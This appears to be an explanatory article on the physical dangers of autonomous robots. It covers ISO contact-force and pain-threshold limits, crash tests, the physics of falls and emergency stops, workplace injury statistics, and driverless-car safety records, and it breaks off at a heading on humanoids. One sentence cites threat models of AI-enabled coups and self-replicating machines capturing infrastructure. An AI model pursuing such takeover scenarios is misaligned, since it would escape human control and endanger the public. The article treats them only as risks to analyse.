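# The physical risks of autonomous robots and the case for governing them

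## What is an autonomous robot, and why does having a body matter?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses a movement and carries it out without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, warehouse carts, walking humanoids and some drones fit this description, and factory arms partly fit it. Such a machine can injure people by accident, through a fault, or because someone deliberately uses it to hurt them.

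The International Organization for Standardization's standard vocabulary, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means driven by motors or similar devices. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps both definitions.

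Autonomy comes in degrees, and the useful measure is how much a machine chooses and does without a person directing each action. A welding arm that repeats one path has little autonomy, while a car that decides when to merge has a lot. Walking machines have also varied in autonomy. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) recount in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that a human operator controlled General Electric's early Walking Truck, while Honda's P2 was the first self-contained two-legged robot to walk under the control of its own onboard computer.

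Under the ISO wording, an arm that a person steers from a distance is only a "robotic device". The line is blurry in practice, because the draft vocabulary also allows a mobile robot to have a remote control. The same humanoid can walk by itself at some times and be steered by a person at others.

### Sense, decide, move

A warehouse robot is carrying a shelf down an aisle when a worker steps out in front of it. Cameras and laser rangefinders detect the worker, and sensors in the wheels and frame measure the robot's speed and position. Software combines these readings into an estimate of where everything is and computes the next movement, in this case braking. The motor controllers turn that command into torque, the wheels push against the floor, and the robot slows. By then, new readings have arrived and the cycle has started again.

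The cycle runs too fast for a person to approve each command. In legged robots, according to Frey and colleagues, scene understanding and route planning run fewer than 30 times a second, the walking controller 50 to 200 times, and the motor controllers 200 to 1,000 times. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and in that time the walking controller issues about 12 to 50 commands. A person can do little more than set the task, watch, and press a stop button.

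For a long time engineers wrote the rules for the "decide" step by hand, one skill at a time. Learned control replaces those rules with a model that engineers train on data or in simulation. For walking, the usual method is reinforcement learning. A simulated robot tries movements, each movement is scored on how well it matches what was intended, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to favor those that score well. Engineers vary quantities such as friction and the weight of the parts during training so that the model still works on a real robot, where those quantities always differ slightly from the simulator's. Walking controllers are small by the standards of modern AI, with fewer than 10 million adjustable numbers.

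*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, an essay that argues for more safety research on robots, describes a shift from separate modules for perception, planning and control to single large models that turn an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" into movement commands. The best-known kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, much as a language model outputs the next word.

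### What the body adds, and what autonomy adds

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of system. Many classical robots, such as the arms on an assembly line, have a body but little ability to reason. Software agents, which are AI programs that plan and carry out tasks on a computer, can reason but have no body. Embodied AI systems have both, and they sense and act in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or drone. Perlo and colleagues concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing, since it helps companies set recent products apart from ordinary robotics. The comparison is still useful because it separates the dangers of having a body from the dangers of being able to reason, which people tend to confuse.

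Embodiment means having a body with sensors and motors, which lets a robot exert physical force. A chatbot's bad advice can cause physical injury only if a person or another machine acts on it, but a comparable error in a robot's software can injure someone directly through the robot's movement. Strength is also part of what buyers pay for. Some four-legged robots can carry up to 180 kilograms, and engineers cannot build a machine that is strong enough for heavy work but too weak to hurt anyone.

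A mobile robot can also exert that force wherever people are. The harm, such as a crushed hand, may be permanent, whereas an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup. The speed of the cycle makes this worse, because a movement is often over before a bystander understands that it has gone wrong.

A body also limits the harm a robot can do. A program can spread to a thousand computers in minutes, but a robot is in one place and has to be built and shipped there. Its battery runs down, and a locked door may stop it. Anyone who argues that robots could one day do damage on the scale of a whole society has to explain how they would get past these limits.

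When a robot is autonomous, no person approves each movement, so no one is in a position to catch each mistake. Its behaviour is also harder to predict, especially when its control is learned, because a trained model has no hand-written rule that an engineer can read to find out why an arm swings left. Frey and colleagues call verifying control policies for legged robots an open problem, and they describe a substantial gap between what these robots can do and what anyone can prove is safe.

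Autonomy also lets one person run many machines, because none of them needs steering. A remote-controlled machine occupies an operator for as long as it runs, so the number of available operators limits the size of the fleet. Needing fewer operators is much of the commercial appeal of autonomy, and it is also why autonomy matters to anyone worried about misuse.

### From a pinched finger to a weapon

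A hazard is a possible source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A fence around a heavy swinging arm lowers the risk, but the arm is still a hazard. Misuse is the deliberate use of a robot to cause harm. *Livestreamers Film Themselves Using Humanoid Robot to Sexually Assault Teen Girl* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in October 2026, Cologne police seized a humanoid that livestreamers had used to harass and sexually assault women in the street.

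Small modular robots are at the low end of the range. People assemble them from repeated units and can rearrange them into different bodies. *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example from Northwestern University in the United States, which the researchers call legged metamachines. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on 6 March 2026.

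Each module consists of two rods joined by a ball. The ball holds a single motor, a battery, a circuit board and motion sensors, so every module is a complete robot. It measures 62 centimetres at full stretch and weighs about 1.4 kilograms. Alone, it can turn on the spot, jump 37 centimetres and roll at 0.46 metres per second, around a third of walking pace. Two modules can fit together in 435 ways, and up to five can form hundreds of billions of different bodies.

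No one could try all of those, so the team compressed the description of each body into eight numbers and had a search algorithm pick promising bodies to simulate. Each body learned to move from scratch in the simulator by reinforcement learning. The researchers then built three of the bodies the search had found, plus a four-legged one of their own design. They had trained all four on a flat simulated floor, but outdoors, without further training, the robots walked over grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots, and righted themselves when they landed upside down.

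In the damage experiment, the team trained specialist controllers for the four-legged body when intact and after various amputations, then trained one general controller to imitate them all. The general controller received no information about which modules were missing, so it had to detect the loss from mismatches between its commands and its sensor readings. On the physical robot, the researchers removed one hind leg, then both, then everything except a single module, cutting at places that had not come up in training. In each case, the general controller moved what was left of the robot further than the original walking controller did, and on the undamaged body it was about as fast.

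A robot built from five modules weighs about seven kilograms and appears to pose little danger. The most likely injury seems to be a pinched finger or a bruised shin. The controller uses only internal sensors, with no camera, so it cannot distinguish a person's leg from a tree root. That hardly matters in a machine of this size, but it would in one weighing two hundred kilograms. The robot's ability to keep walking after losing a limb would also matter more in a larger machine, because it makes the robot harder to stop by breaking it. In these experiments, the learned controller ran on a separate computer that sent commands over WiFi, which gave the researchers an easy way to intervene. However, they note that the walking controller is in principle small enough to run inside a module.

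The publicity claimed more than the experiments showed. Northwestern Engineering's *Evolved Robots Are Born to Run and Refuse to Die* describes modules that "snap together" and a lost leg that can roll home and rejoin its team. In the study, people bolted the modules together with six screws at each joint, and a single module could not roll across grass. Yu and colleagues state that their robots cannot yet add modules, rearrange or repair themselves, or make copies of themselves. Self-reproduction would matter most for the long-run danger, and nothing in the study comes close to it.

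The fenced factory arm is next on the scale. It is far stronger than a metamachine and may be strong enough to kill, but it still ranks low because people stay out of its way. ISO calls the area where protective devices are active the "safeguarded space". The risk stays low as long as nobody is inside that space while the arm is running, so it depends on human behaviour as much as on the machine.

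A mobile warehouse robot brings the hazard to where people work. Its safeguarded space can change from moment to moment, and ISO notes that special markers on floors and walls or software limits in its internal map may restrict its travel. Where software does the job of a steel fence, an out-of-date map can make the safeguard fail, a risk the fence does not have.

Humanoids and driverless cars bring robots into homes and streets, among people who have had no safety training and may never have agreed to be near a robot. A humanoid is shaped roughly like a person and usually has to balance actively to stay upright. Cutting the power, the industry's oldest safety measure, stops an arm that is bolted to the floor, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. A driverless car is stable, but it is far heavier and faster than a humanoid.

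Armed autonomous systems are at the top of the scale because they are built to cause harm, so better engineering makes them more dangerous. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had already built and deployed AI-controlled drones designed to kill, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. Some researchers extend the scale beyond single weapons. In *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI*, Alt lists scenarios such as AI-enabled coups and self-replicating machines that capture infrastructure.

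This order combines how badly a machine can hurt someone, how many people are within its reach, and whether anyone wants it to hurt them. Strength is only part of this, so the humanoid ranks above the factory arm even though the arm is stronger.

### The position under test

A common view is that autonomous robots pose little physical risk today, but that researchers and governments should practise ethical foresight, which means identifying and preparing for a technology's moral problems before it matures. On this view, robots could become far more dangerous, so states should give robotics the kind of governance they already give nuclear technology and biotechnology.

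Some people who build robots hold parts of this position. Sam Kriegman, who led the metamachine study, discussed his earlier work on AI that designs robots in an interview printed in The Daily Northwestern's *Nature, nurture or both* (2023). "A hammer can be used for good and bad," he said. He called ethical discussion and vigilance essential, but added that his team's control over the system on a computer reduced worries about a takeover. The comparison with nuclear technology also has advocates in practice. *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*, by Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) at Princeton University, describes a device to guard robots against dual use, in which a technology serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Their group also works on nuclear verification and biotechnology.

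Someone can accept some parts of the position without accepting all three. They may agree that the risk is small and that foresight is wise, but think that a robot has more in common with a car or a power tool than with a reactor, in which case product-safety law would be the better model. Strict control of any kind may also be impractical. RAND, an American research institute, studied the combination of highly capable AI with mobile, dexterous robots and took the security risks seriously. It judged that the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh the risks in many contexts, and it found no straightforward regulation that would block the risky combinations of abilities without hindering the useful ones.

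## How does a robot injure a person?

A moving robot can injure someone in four main ways: hitting them, trapping part of their body against something solid, running over them, or falling on them. When a robot hits someone who is free to move, the body recoils and contact usually ends within a fraction of a second. A trapped, or clamped, body cannot recoil, so the force keeps rising until the robot stops or something breaks. Running someone over is a form of clamping in which the floor is the second surface and the robot's weight supplies the force. A falling robot strikes the person first and may then pin them to the ground.

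### A speed limit based on pain

In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods, called power and force limiting, lets a robot touch a person as long as the contact stays below the threshold of pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for installing industrial robots, includes these limits unchanged.

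The method treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the part of the body it hits, and the spring is the tissue that compresses at the point of contact. The highest permitted speed is

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}$$

where

- $v$ is the robot's speed relative to the person at the moment of contact, in metres per second;
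- $F$ is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, in newtons (one newton is about the weight of a 100-gram object);
- $k$ is the stiffness of that part of the body, in newtons per metre;
- $m_H$ is the effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that actually takes part in the collision, in kilograms;
- $m_R$ is the effective mass of the robot, which ISO estimates as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying;
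- $\mu$ is the "reduced mass", a combination of the two that is always smaller than the lighter one.

The formula is derived from the energy the tissue absorbs. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. Compression peaks at that instant, when the tissue has absorbed an energy of $\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2$. A spring under a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ at its limit, gives the highest allowable speed. Zanella and colleagues point out that whether the robot then bounces off makes no difference, because the compression has already peaked.

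*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists ISO's values for hands and fingers as a permitted force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. If a robot with 24 kilograms of moving parts and no load hits the back of a person's hand, the robot's effective mass is 12 kilograms and the reduced mass of robot and hand is 0.57 kilograms. ISO doubles the permitted force to 280 newtons for the first half second of contact, so the speed limit is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second, which is roughly walking pace.

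If the hand is lying flat on a table, it cannot recoil, so it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 12 kilograms. With the 140-newton limit for longer contact, the permitted speed is 140 / √(12 × 75,000), or about 0.15 metres per second, which is a ninth of the earlier limit.

Zanella and colleagues recommend this second calculation wherever a robot could trap someone. On their reading, ISO lowers the permitted force for a trapped hand but still treats the hand as free to recoil, which would allow 0.68 metres per second in this example. The specification is also ambiguous. It calls contact "transient" if the body part can recoil and "quasi-static" if the robot can clamp it. A quick blow to a hand on a table has features of both, and *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) sets out four ways to assess such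 a case.

A slow robot can therefore still hurt someone. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 has a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 metres per second counts as safe. At that speed, the robot in the example would press on the trapped hand with about 240 newtons, above the 140-newton limit.

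The estimate of the robot's mass is another weak point, because an arm's effective mass depends on its pose and on the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO's half-the-mass rule often overestimates the effective mass, which makes robots needlessly slow, but that in some poses it underestimates the mass and lets them move too fast.

### Where the pain limits come from

Some of the limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) paid for the work and summarises it in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66. A device pressed a probe against 29 places on each person's body with steadily increasing force, and the volunteers pushed a button when it began to hurt. Three rounds of testing produced 12,047 measurements.

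Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the pad of the index finger of the weaker hand, the median threshold was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 newtons or less and another tenth felt none below 102. The median for the chewing muscle was 15 newtons. From the second round on, ten volunteers developed a total of 16 small bruises. DGUV concluded that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping in healthy people, but cautioned against applying them to sick people.

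Pain is a cautious limit because it usually begins before tissue is damaged. The Mainz experiment supplied ISO's pressure limits for slow contact, but its device only pressed slowly, so it could not show how people respond to a sudden blow. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, write that most of the limits in the 2016 specification were provisional because a complete set of verified values did not yet exist. The 140-newton force limit for the hand is one of the limits that came from older literature.

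Behrens and Pliske reported on three further studies, which the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg ran between 2015 and 2019. To test impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kilograms into volunteers and raised its speed in small steps, to a maximum of 1.25 metres per second, until the person said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds to keep them from tensing their muscles before a blow. The studies produced about 29,000 results, which Behrens and Pliske judged sufficient for a full set of verified limits, but the 2025 standard kept the 2016 values.

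Neither group tested children. The Fraunhofer rig suited people between 1.65 and 2.10 metres tall, and doctors turned away volunteers with conditions that might put them at risk. They also ruled out tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there could disturb nearby nerves and make the volunteer faint. Both groups pressed or struck the same spots more than once, but only over a few sessions, so the tests provide little evidence about workers whom a robot bumps many times a shift for years. Behrens and Pliske acknowledge that earlier research had not ruled out the possibility that repeated blows affect the pain threshold.

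The experiments also used smooth probes, but a robot's gripper may have corners, which concentrate the force on a small area of skin. ISO therefore limits pressure as well as force, though neither limit was designed for knives or needles. A robot has to meet both limits, so the permitted force grows with the contact area up to a certain size and then stays constant.

### What crash tests found

Pain limits don't establish how badly a robot that exceeds them could hurt someone. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes how researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested this at the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre. They drove a 14-kilogram robot arm into a standard crash-test dummy at up to 2 metres per second. Every injury measure for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the range that car testers rate as good.

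They then let the arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second on the head. The volunteer was not injured. This is consistent with the dummy tests, but a test of one person with one kind of robot cannot establish a safe speed for everyone.

The next tests used three industrial robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, and a simplified dummy head. The team's simulations had predicted that beyond a certain mass, extra weight would hardly affect the damage, and the tests confirmed this. The two heaviest robots produced similar scores on the Head Injury Criterion, a car-safety measure based on how violently the head accelerates. Even when the 2,350-kilogram robot struck at 3.7 metres per second, the score corresponded to only a 3.6 percent probability of serious head injury.

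The contact formula explains this. When the robot is much heavier than the head, the reduced mass is close to the mass of the head alone, so making the robot heavier barely changes it. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an enormous robot at 2 metres per second to running into a wall at that speed, which would hurt but probably not be fatal.

The Head Injury Criterion, however, was designed to detect life-threatening injuries and misses broken bones. The team's simulations, which used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, suggested that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at speeds of 0.5 to 1 metre per second.

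The results were completely different when the head was clamped. In these simulations, each robot hit a head that could not move at 2 metres per second, and braked as hard as it could from the moment of contact.

| Robot | Weight | Force on the upper jaw | Force on the forehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLR lightweight arm | 14 kg | 1,200 N | 3,500 N |
| Small industrial robot | 54 kg | 2,200 N | 6,900 N |
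| Medium industrial robot | 235 kg | 5,100 N | 16,300 N |
| Large industrial robot | 2,350 kg | 23,600 N | 86,300 N |

The upper jaw breaks at about 660 newtons, so all four robots would fracture it. Only the lightweight arm would not fracture the forehead. A trapped head cannot move away, so it absorbs the robot's energy until the robot stops, and a heavier robot has more energy. The team concluded that a large robot could kill someone by clamping their head or chest.

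A light robot can also crush someone slowly. When its arm is almost straight, a small turn of the "elbow" moves the hand only slightly but with very great force, much as a person can push hardest with a nearly straight leg. In the team's analysis of a rigid arm with no collision detection, the zone in which the arm could injure the upper jaw began 27 centimetres before the arm was fully straight. Software that detected the contact and reversed the arm shrank the zone to about 2 centimetres.

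The same collision-detection software did not help in a fast, free impact. The force on the dummy's head peaked and faded within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the motors could slow the arm enough. A soft cover reduced the blow. Collision detection is therefore useful mainly against clamping, and only speed limits, light construction and padding reduce the first hit.

These tests have limits. The clamping forces came from simulations, because nobody could ethically measure them on a person. The data on broken bones came from experiments on dead bodies, and Haddadin and colleagues warn that the results do not apply to children or elderly people. The tests also did not cover secondary impacts, such as a person's head hitting the floor after a robot knocks them over.

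A robot arm that is safe when empty may be dangerous when it holds a knife. In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, DLR researchers tested sharp tools mounted on a robot against biological tissue. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) summarise DLR's experiments with screwdrivers, knives and needles in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. Without collision detection, the tools cut or stabbed deep into the tissue, but the researchers saw no injuries when the robot detected the contact and stopped. Tests on tissue samples cannot show what would happen to a person who flinches or pulls away.

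### Wheels, falls and energy

A robot that drives over someone's foot presses down with its weight whether or not its motors are running. A 400-kilogram warehouse robot on four wheels puts about 1,000 newtons on each wheel. ISO's list of force limits has no entry for the foot, but its limit for the lower leg is 130 newtons. Hamrikova and colleagues note that broken legs and pelvises are typical injuries from mobile robots.

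Being hit by such a robot is also worse than one might expect from the crash tests. ISO gives the lower leg an effective mass of 75 kilograms, the weight of a whole person, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it away. Applying the contact formula to a 400-kilogram robot hitting a shin gives a permitted speed of only about 0.13 metres per second. A robot that slow would be of little use in a warehouse, so a faster one has to detect people and stop before it touches them.

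Energy is a rough way to compare very different machines. The figures that follow are calculations of the energy available to do harm, which is always more than a person would absorb.

A metamachine module, a small jointed robot from Northwestern University, weighs 1.37 kilograms, based on the part weights listed by Yu and colleagues. Rolling at 0.46 metres per second, it has about 0.15 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a half-litre bottle of water dropped from 3 centimetres. Landing from a 37-centimetre jump, it has about 5 joules, as much as the same bottle dropped from a metre.

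Its motor is a little more worrying. At its peak torque of 12 newton-metres, it can press with about 50 newtons near the tip of a rod, 24 centimetres from the axis, and about 170 newtons near the central ball, 7 centimetres from the axis. The force near the ball exceeds ISO's 140-newton limit for fingers. A finger caught there would probably hurt, though a serious injury to a healthy adult seems unlikely.

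If a 91-kilogram humanoid fell and its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 metres, it would release about 700 joules, roughly 140 times as much as the jumping module. The energy is proportional to the weight, so a 35-kilogram humanoid would release about 275 joules over the same drop.

Haddadin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers dropped cadaver heads onto the ground. Below 50 joules the skull usually stayed whole. Between 50 and 100 joules it fractured, and above 200 joules blood vessels tore as well. A robot falling with 700 joules of energy would lose much of it to the floor and its own frame, but less than a third of that energy would be enough to cause both injuries.

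### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

Haddadin and colleagues describe two kinds of emergency stop for robot arms. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately and the brakes engage. In a category 1 stop, the motors stop the arm as fast as they can. The arm stays where it stopped in both cases.

An emergency stop is not a complete solution even for an arm. A heavy arm takes time to stop, and the table above gives the forces with maximum braking already applied. Brakes that lock an arm in place can also keep a person trapped, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes.

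A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its controller keeps making small corrections. If the power goes off, the corrections stop and the joints either go limp or lock. A robot with locked joints may stay up if it was standing still with its weight over its feet, but in the middle of a step it will topple. By a rough calculation, a robot that is already leaning by 5 degrees, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, takes about one second to fall. That gives a bystander little time to move away, and a small child or a person in a wheelchair may be unable to.

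Designers can instead make the stop button trigger a controlled descent, in which the robot crouches, kneels or sits before the power goes off. For less urgent problems, the robot can freeze its arms and keep balancing. Both responses need the motors, battery, sensors and software to keep working at least a moment longer, and a fault in one of them may be why someone pressed the button. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and identifies control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls as a current research trend.

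Other measures do not depend on the robot's software. A wide wheeled base keeps a robot upright without power, but it cannot climb stairs. Lighter limbs and padding soften a fall. Factory managers can keep people farther from a robot than its height, but a family cannot do that in a kitchen.

A humanoid robot is hardest to stop safely when it is already hurting someone. If it is crushing a person's hand, cutting the power may loosen its grip but also make it fall on them. A controlled crouch avoids the fall but keeps the motors running while the hand is still caught. A designer who gives the robot a single stop button has to choose one of these responses without knowing what the emergency will be.

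## How often have robots hurt people so far?

Most statistics on robot injuries come from factories, and all of them are incomplete. The US government's census of deaths at work had no separate code for robots between 1992 and 2017, so counting robot deaths in that period means searching the written description of each accident for words such as "robot" or "driverless". These searches mostly find deaths involving fixed industrial arms, which have little autonomy. Driverless cars have a much larger and better-measured record. The only records for humanoids are news reports.

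### Four records of accidents at work

The count of deaths comes from *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency. He searched the census, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news stories, and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) analysed reports of severe injuries that employers had sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator.

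Less serious injuries appear in insurance records. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 2,399 possible cases in the database of Ohio's state-run insurer and kept 1,076 after three reviewers read each one. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) compiled cases in South Korea from labour ministry statistics and accident investigations.

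| Place and period | What the researchers counted | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1992–2017 | Deaths at work | 41 | 1.6 |
| US, 2015–2022 | Severe accidents | 77 | 10 |
| Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 | 54 |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | Accidents that injured an operator | 369 | 34 |

The totals depend heavily on how serious an injury has to be before it counts. Ohio's insurer covers only about two-thirds of the state's workers, yet it received more than five times as many robot-related claims a year as there were severe accidents in the national OSHA reports. Most of the Ohio injuries were minor, and in 85 percent of the claims the worker needed only medical care and missed at most seven days of work. One claim was for a death, and six were for permanent total disability. Those six accounted for about half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

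The true numbers are higher. Layne believes he missed some deaths because he did not search for terms such as "manipulator" and some descriptions were too brief to identify a robot. Suresh and colleagues point out that the data omit most very large employers in Ohio, which insure themselves, and workers who do not file claims because they fear retaliation. The Korean study's range of 27 to 49 accidents a year is unreliable because the study places the lowest figure in 2007, two years before its data begin.

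The Ohio total is also too broad, because it includes many injuries that had nothing to do with a robot's movements. Only 58 percent of the claims involved contact with an object or equipment. Another 21 percent were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting a robot part, and 11 percent were for falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

### Who gets hurt, and when

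The first robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979. According to Layne, a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and continued its task, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes. In a case NIOSH investigated in 1984, a robot's arm struck and killed a worker who had entered the enclosure of an automated die-casting system without shutting off the power.

Many later deaths followed a similar pattern. Of the 41 that Layne found, 34 (83 percent) involved stationary robots, and in 32 (78 percent) a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 cases. The maintenance tasks described were usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs bring a person inside the fence for a few minutes, often because production has stopped and someone wants to restart it.

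The Korean accidents look similar. Lee and colleagues attribute 43 percent of them to maintenance and 11 percent to installation or preparation. The other 46 percent happened while the robot was in operation, typically when the worker was doing something unusual, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the machine. About half of all the accidents crushed or trapped part of the worker's body, and 36 percent were collisions. Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury, followed by the head and face.

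Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, and in 148 of these the behaviour was "access to dangerous places or parts". An engineer could blame many of the same accidents on inadequate guarding, since nothing stopped the worker from reaching in. Sanders and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the American data and call for better guards and for collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. The two explanations lead to different remedies, but in both, the usual problem is that a person is within reach of a machine that is following its program, and few of the accidents seem to involve a bad decision by the robot.

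Mobile robots tend to cause different injuries from stationary ones. In the OSHA reports, 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Another 23 accidents with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Mobile robots account for 30 percent of these severe accidents, compared with 17 percent of the deaths that Layne found in an earlier period and 6 percent of the Ohio claims. Mobile robots may be causing a growing share of the harm, but the three studies measured different things, so the difference could also come from their methods.

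Even a mobile robot can kill during maintenance. Layne describes a worker who was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when the vehicle restarted and crushed the worker.

### Are 41 deaths many?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,147 deaths at work from all causes in the United States in 2017. At 1.6 deaths a year, robots account for roughly 3 in every 10,000 of these deaths. This small share does not show that working beside a robot is safe, because most workers never go near one.

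Deaths per robot are a better basis for comparison. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, put the number of industrial robots in the United States at roughly 260,000 in 2017. Layne found nine deaths from 2013 to 2017, or 1.8 a year, which is about one death a year for every 145,000 robots. This rate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because some of the deaths may have involved vehicles that the federation does not count as industrial robots.

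A rate per robot still doesn't account for how much time people spend within reach of one, and no one has recorded those hours nationally. A welding arm in a locked enclosure may have a person beside it for an hour a month, while a household humanoid could have people beside it all day. The low death rate in factories largely reflects how well fences work, so it would be a mistake to apply it to robots without them.

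The trend is encouraging. US deaths stayed roughly level, at seven to nine in each five-year period from 1998, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Deaths per robot therefore fell, unless the United States was a major exception to that growth. Suresh and colleagues found that claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent between 2001 and 2020, and claims for longer absences by 61 percent.

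They suggest that new safety standards may have contributed to the fall, but they could not confirm this because they lacked the reliable employee numbers needed to calculate rates. Ohio also lost many factory jobs over those two decades, and the data end in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted production.

Robots also prevent injuries, which these counts don't take into account. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study in which exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4 percent and disability by 5 percent. They also cite research on developing countries, where injury rates rose in the first years after industries adopted robots and fell later, as safety regulation took effect. If that pattern is general, a low injury rate in a mature industry is a poor guide to the injury rate in the early years of a new kind of robot.

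Suresh and colleagues classed only 34 of the 1,076 Ohio factory claims, about 3 percent, as involving an "autonomous" or "automatic" robot, although they could not classify another 227. In one of the 34, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand. The researchers classed 76 percent of all the claims as "collaborative", but that category covers tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling, so it probably reflects the type of work more than whether the robot was built to touch people safely.

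### Driverless cars and surgical robots

Of the robots with a long safety record, driverless cars are the most autonomous. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the largest published record. Its analysts compare the crash rate per mile of cars that have nobody at the wheel to that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. They count every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

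The newest peer-reviewed comparison, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. In its summary of the paper, Waymo reports 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* adds that the study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries.

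Waymo's own later figures also show fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, and Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, it reports a reduction of 95 percent.

The percentages for serious crashes are based on very small numbers. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the company's previous update, in which 94 percent fewer serious crashes meant 45 fewer. Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 48. A few more crashes would change the percentage noticeably, but even with ten, Waymo's cars would have had about a fifth as many as human drivers.

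The record is still too short to compare deaths with those from human driving. Crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, or about three per 270 million miles. With so few deaths expected, a higher or lower count would be hard to distinguish from chance. The national average also includes rural roads and motorways, where crashes tend to be deadlier than on city streets.

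According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the record is also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. It covers only one company, so it is weak evidence about a competitor with different sensors and software.

Waymo's results are good evidence that autonomy does not in itself make a machine dangerous. They do not transfer easily to other robots, because human driving is dangerous and so an easy standard to beat. People almost never injure anyone by folding laundry, so a humanoid robot that took over the task could be much safer per hour than a driverless car and still add to the number of injuries in the home.

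Many deaths and injuries have also been reported in robotic surgery, but they are little evidence about the risks of autonomy because a surgeon steers the instruments. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) counted 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. A report does not establish that the robot caused the harm, since patients also die in operations without robots.

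### Humanoids in front of audiences

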